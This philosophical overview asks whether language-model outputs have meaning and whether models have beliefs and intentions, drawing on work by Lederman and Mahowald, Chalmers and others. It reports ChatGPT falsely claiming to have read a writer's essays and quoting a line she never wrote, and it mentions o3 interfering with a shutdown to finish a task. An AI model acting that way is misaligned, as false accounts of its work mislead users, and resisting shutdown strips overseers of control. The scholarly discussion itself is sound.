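Language models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't simply be copying. To show how a new sentence could still inherit its meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler, imaginary programs. One picks words at random from a collection of human texts. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning. But if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the order of the words is an accident, and Lederman and Mahowald don't think the whole string means anything. Another program takes a sentence someone wrote and replaces the name in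 it with another name. If a person wrote "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the program might turn it into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but clearly means something, because the program preserved the structure of the original.

Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve something more general, which they call intelligibility. People can understand what a model writes if they can understand the text it was trained on, but not if that text is gibberish. The meanings of the model's words, and the ways they combine into sentences, therefore come from the training text. This explains how ChatGPT's "Berdychiv" could name a town in Ukraine without ChatGPT intending anything, since the only intentions needed are those of the people who wrote about the town.

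It doesn't explain "the velm", because nobody had used that word for the tower before. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. In another of their examples, only the name is new. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century and wrote a famous pamphlet supporting the rights of the third estate. Starlight later became paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

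### Looking for a human who intended it

A defender of the library view could look for someone else whose intentions give the new name its meaning. The people who rated the model's replies during training are unlikely candidates, because Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such feedback could also do these tasks well enough.

The developers' intentions are a more promising source of meaning for these names. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the number refers to that temperature because the makers intended every reading to work that way. Developers might similarly intend any name their model coins to refer to whatever the model is describing. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's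 model could produce meaningful names.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out another difficulty in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. When software turns weather data into a written forecast, its designers have decided which words will report which data, so the forecast can take its meaning from their decisions. A chatbot's developers make no such decisions about its replies.

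The user's intentions may be a better candidate for what gives the names their meaning, since she asked for them. She could intend "the velm" to refer to whichever part fits the model's description, much as a couple might agree to name their boat after the first word on a random page. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program feeding random words to a model might happen to produce the same request. The model's new names would still seem to refer, although no user had intended anything. But our sense of what words mean in such a strange case is weak evidence, and the user's intention could still be what gives the names their meaning when somebody really has asked for them.

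Lederman and Mahowald think the best option for the library view is that a name means what its readers can learn from it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever developed a theory of this kind in 2021. The objection is that, on this theory, too many things would have meaning. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croaks, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

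We could also deny that "the velm" refers to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that nothing a language model writes has a literal meaning, because literal meaning would require intentions that models can't plausibly have. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) suggests that talking to a chatbot involves make-believe, and that we learn from it much as we learn from fiction.

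If a chatbot's words mean nothing, however, they can't be false, and it is hard to say what is wrong with them when they mislead us. Stone and Stojnić discuss the case of Amanda Guinzburg, a writer who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it links to the essays, and it praised them lavishly. When she asked whether it was reading them, it said that it had read every word and that a line about Instagram had stuck with it. She had never written that line, and ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, so we want to call its answer false.

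Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that Guinzburg only took the answer to have a meaning. Stone and Stojnić think that this reply would make much of what people say meaningless too. They imagine a doctor who means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but texts a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions, although he never intended to give her any.

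Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the more limited view that a model's invented names lack meaning even though its ordinary words have it. But on that view, a sentence containing an invented name, such as "the velm is taller than the gate", would be neither true nor false, though anyone can check it by looking at the picture.

### A name without an intention behind it

Stone and Stojnić deny that a word needs an intention behind it to be meaningful, even when a person says it. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and she has then said the word "bat" without intending to. According to the psychological theories they draw on, thinking of a racket activates several related words in memory, and occasionally the wrong one is selected. They conclude that which word a speaker has produced depends on which stored item she selected and on the history connecting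 that item to the word's first use. They find a similar kind of selection in language models.

This solves the problem of the frog, whose croak isn't the English word "rain" because it doesn't come from a stored word that other speakers passed on. It also suggests how a model could coin a name. Stone and Stojnić hold that people coin words by making conventional moves in a conversation, and English has formulas for this, such as "I'll call this tower the velm". Perhaps the model names the tower just by using the formula in the right place, as a registrar can marry a couple by saying the right words even if she is thinking about something else.

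Slips of the tongue are weak support for this last step, because "bat" was already a word. The philosopher Gareth Evans gives a better example. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used the name for the island, and it eventually became the island's name. This shows that a name can acquire a new referent without anybody intending to rename anything. But Polo did intend to talk about the island, so the example doesn't show that a speaker with no intentions could have done the same.

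If a theory like Stone and Stojnić's succeeds, we can explain what "the velm" refers to without ascribing intentions to a model. Lederman and Mahowald accept that such a theory is possible. But they argue that anyone who denies that models have attitudes needs such a theory, while someone who ascribes attitudes to models can use the standard explanation of how people introduce names. They claim only that this is some evidence that models have attitudes.

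### What an intention to name would predict

Even if we know why a name refers to something, we still have to explain why the model uses it consistently. Lederman and Mahowald turn to interpretationism here, and judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of situations and are easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts very little, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this.

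Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. We can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge by saying that it now believes this, but we can make the same prediction without mentioning belief, because "Harvard" is now in the text the model is continuing. The same was true in the one trial in which ChatGPT wrongly said that Balzac married in Paris instead of Berdychiv.

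Marion Starlight is a more interesting case because GPT-4's reply never mentions Robespierre. If GPT-4 intended the name to stand for him, we should expect it to answer "Arras" when asked where Starlight came from. But by the end of the reply, anyone who knows French history could recognise Robespierre from the description and predict the same answer. The intention would make a difference to prediction near the beginning, when GPT-4 had introduced the name and said only that Starlight was born in the eighteenth century. Researchers could have it continue from there a hundred times. If it had already settled on Robespierre, nearly every continuation should describe him. Otherwise, some might describe Mozart or Marie Antoinette.

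Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss a similar test using the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model can say it has thought of an object and answer sensibly, but if we regenerate the reply in which it reveals the object, it may name a different one that also fits all its answers. In that case, it had not chosen an object at the start.

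There is slight evidence that something like this happened with Starlight. The most famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived Robespierre by more than forty years. But Robespierre wrote pamphlets too, and people also mix up facts about someone they have firmly in mind. Much better evidence would come from generating the reply again, or from looking for activity related to Robespierre inside the model before the text identifies him. Researchers found "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku in much the same way, before the model wrote the rhyming line.

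In the castle example, repeated continuations should agree, because the text already connects "the velm" with a particular tower. We could predict the model's later uses of the word from its training on human writing, in which people who introduce a name usually keep using it for the same thing. Saying that the model intends the word for that tower is convenient, but it would not make the prediction more accurate.

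### Three ways to ascribe less

Guinzburg's conversation is hard to explain for anyone who ascribes the full range of human attitudes to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT believed it had read her essays, it is hard to see where that belief came from. If it was lying to please her, it lied badly, because she was the person most likely to notice that it had invented the quotation.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then use words like "believes" and "wants" without crediting the model with human characteristics it doesn't have. ChatGPT was playing an attentive editor, and an editor who has read an essay will mention lines that impressed her. So we should expect ChatGPT to quote lines confidently whether or not it has retrieved the text. We would have no particular reason to expect this if we credited it with the full range of human attitudes. We should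 also expect its apparent beliefs to change if the user asks for a different character.

Shanahan's later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), describes role play as a way to use human-like language "with a degree of impunity". But role play still requires intentional vocabulary, now applied to the character, since we can't describe an attentive editor without saying what she notices and thinks. An actor also plays a part on purpose, so if a model played one in the same sense, it would have an intention of its own. Saying that a model plays a character should therefore mean only that it produces the text such a character would produce, and its training can explain why it does that.

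Ascribing the intention to a character doesn't explain the castle very well either. If Conan Doyle had made Sherlock Holmes nickname a real London street, the nickname would refer to the street because Conan Doyle intended it to. Holmes doesn't exist, so he can't name anything outside the story. The model's picture is also outside the story, since it is on the user's screen, but on Shanahan and colleagues' account, the character who named the tower has no author whose intentions could make the name refer to it.

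Frankish ascribes attitudes to the model itself but gives it very few desires. On his account, ChatGPT wanted only to play the chat game by replying cooperatively, not to inform Guinzburg or deceive her. We should therefore expect each reply to suit her latest message, with no lasting effort to defend earlier ones. This fits what happened when she pressed it further. ChatGPT admitted that it had been unable to open one of the essays and promised an honest explanation, but it still falsely implied that it had read others.

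Frankish's account also fits how developers train chatbots. Stone and Stojnić point out that training scores reward particular replies in particular conversations. Nothing guarantees that replies expressing a given claim will score better than replies expressing another. We would expect them to score better if the model had learned to want to communicate that claim.

Frankish thus ascribes beliefs to a model, such as that Balzac married in Berdychiv, but no desires to inform, persuade or deceive. His account suits a chatbot better than an agent that works for hours with software tools. To predict that o3 would interfere with a shutdown to finish its maths problems, we need to ascribe to it a goal beyond giving a cooperative reply.

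Bram van Dijk and colleagues argued in 2023 that ascribing mental states is a practical choice. We ascribe them to other people because this lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work, and we can decide whether to ascribe them to models on the same basis. This view does not itself predict what ChatGPT will do, but it implies that Guinzburg should use whichever description works best. Finding out whether the software could open her links would have helped her more than considering what ChatGPT believed.

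On van Dijk and colleagues' approach, we use intentional vocabulary where it helps and drop it where another description works better. Unlike full ascription, this approach doesn't let us infer one attitude from another. It may be useful to say that a model thinks Lu works at Harvard, but it doesn't follow that the model wants to tell us the truth about Lu. Which description is useful also depends on who is asking, because a developer with the training record can often do without intentional vocabulary that a user needs.

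### The case for full ascription

Cappelen and Dever reject all such limits in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which can know, believe and want things. They start from observations that most users would accept, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They infer from these that it has knowledge, beliefs and intentions, because someone who answers a question typically knows the answer, someone who knows something believes it, and someone who acts has intentions. When critics point out that ChatGPT makes things up and reasons badly, Cappelen and Dever reply that people do too.

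The first step is the weakest. Chisholm's cash register also gives answers, but nobody infers that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the register doesn't really answer questions, whereas ChatGPT does. But if really answering a question requires knowing or intending something, we can't observe that ChatGPT answers questions without assuming much of what they want to prove. Stone and Stojnić make the related complaint that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in a system that works the way ChatGPT does.

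Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. After arguing that models have internal representations, they consider whether the models' outputs are stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals. They think models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but they call the data "not decisive". They openly say that this is the weakest step in their case. The shutdown experiments strengthen it a little, since several models worked around an obstacle to finish a task. They also show how easily a change of wording can alter what a model seems to want.

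### Which entity would hold the attitudes

If something intended "the velm" to name the tower, we can still ask what that something was. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" so that he can ask what has these states without first settling whether they are genuine. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his criteria for a good candidate. It should process what the user writes and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and match the ones we ascribe to it.

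Suppose that after the first model names the velm, the company's software passes the conversation to a second model, which keeps using the word correctly. The user then asks for a tour of the castle in the voice of a villain, and the villain also uses the word. Meanwhile, someone else starts a new conversation with the first model. The table shows whether each candidate would still be the one that coined the word.

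| What holds the attitudes | After the change of model | When only the character changes | In the new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, meaning its weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hardware that runs it | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| The virtual instance, meaning the model running on one conversation | No | Yes | No |
| The thread, meaning the conversation with whichever models continue it | Yes | Yes | No |
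| A character in one virtual instance | No | No | No |
| A character of one model across conversations | No | No | Yes, if the character is the same |

The weights are a poor candidate for the castle, because they also produce replies in many conversations in which "velm" means nothing. Chalmers adds that the weights don't change as a conversation goes on, and that a model's behaviour varies too much between contexts for it to have one coherent set of attitudes. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and the same chip can handle several conversations at once.

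Chalmers prefers the thread, because it lasts through the whole conversation even if the model changes. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticises this approach for concentrating on the machinery and neglecting phenomenology, or what experience is like. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts in the relevant sense. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion.

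Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks what happens inside the network. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that it can retrieve when processing later tokens. When the word "velm" comes up again, the model can retrieve what it has already computed about the tower. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by today's standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. They think these connections are far richer than a transcript and favour the virtual instance over the thread.

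The stored numbers depend only on the weights and the text so far, so the size of these figures doesn't show that the connections add any information. If the software deleted the stored numbers and ran the same model over the text again, it would get them back, apart from tiny rounding differences. Knowing whether the software had kept or recalculated them therefore wouldn't help us predict the model's next reply, but knowing that a second model had taken over might, since that model might take "velm" to mean the gate. This gives us a good reason to distinguish the two virtual instances, because their weights differ and not because the stored numbers persist.

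*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters themselves have mental states. It draws on Dennett's idea that beliefs are real patterns, which in this case develop between the user and the model and leave a record in the conversation. If this is right, a character could survive a change of model, just as a television detective can keep her personality when a new writer takes over the series. The character would survive only if the new model continued the pattern closely enough, which we would have to check in each case.

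Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidates are the virtual instance and the two that involve characters. To predict how a model will use "velm", we need to know which conversation it is in. Ascribing attitudes to a character that reappears across conversations is more useful for predicting the harmful answers of a model trained on flawed code. They accept that one model may have several kinds of mind, and other philosophers have suggested counting minds differently for different purposes.

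That is easy to accept if we ascribe attitudes only to predict behaviour, because we can choose whichever holder gives the best predictions, but harder if models might have interests that we could harm. Closing a conversation for good ends the thread but leaves the weights intact, so whether anything has been lost depends on whether the thread, the weights or neither had the interests.
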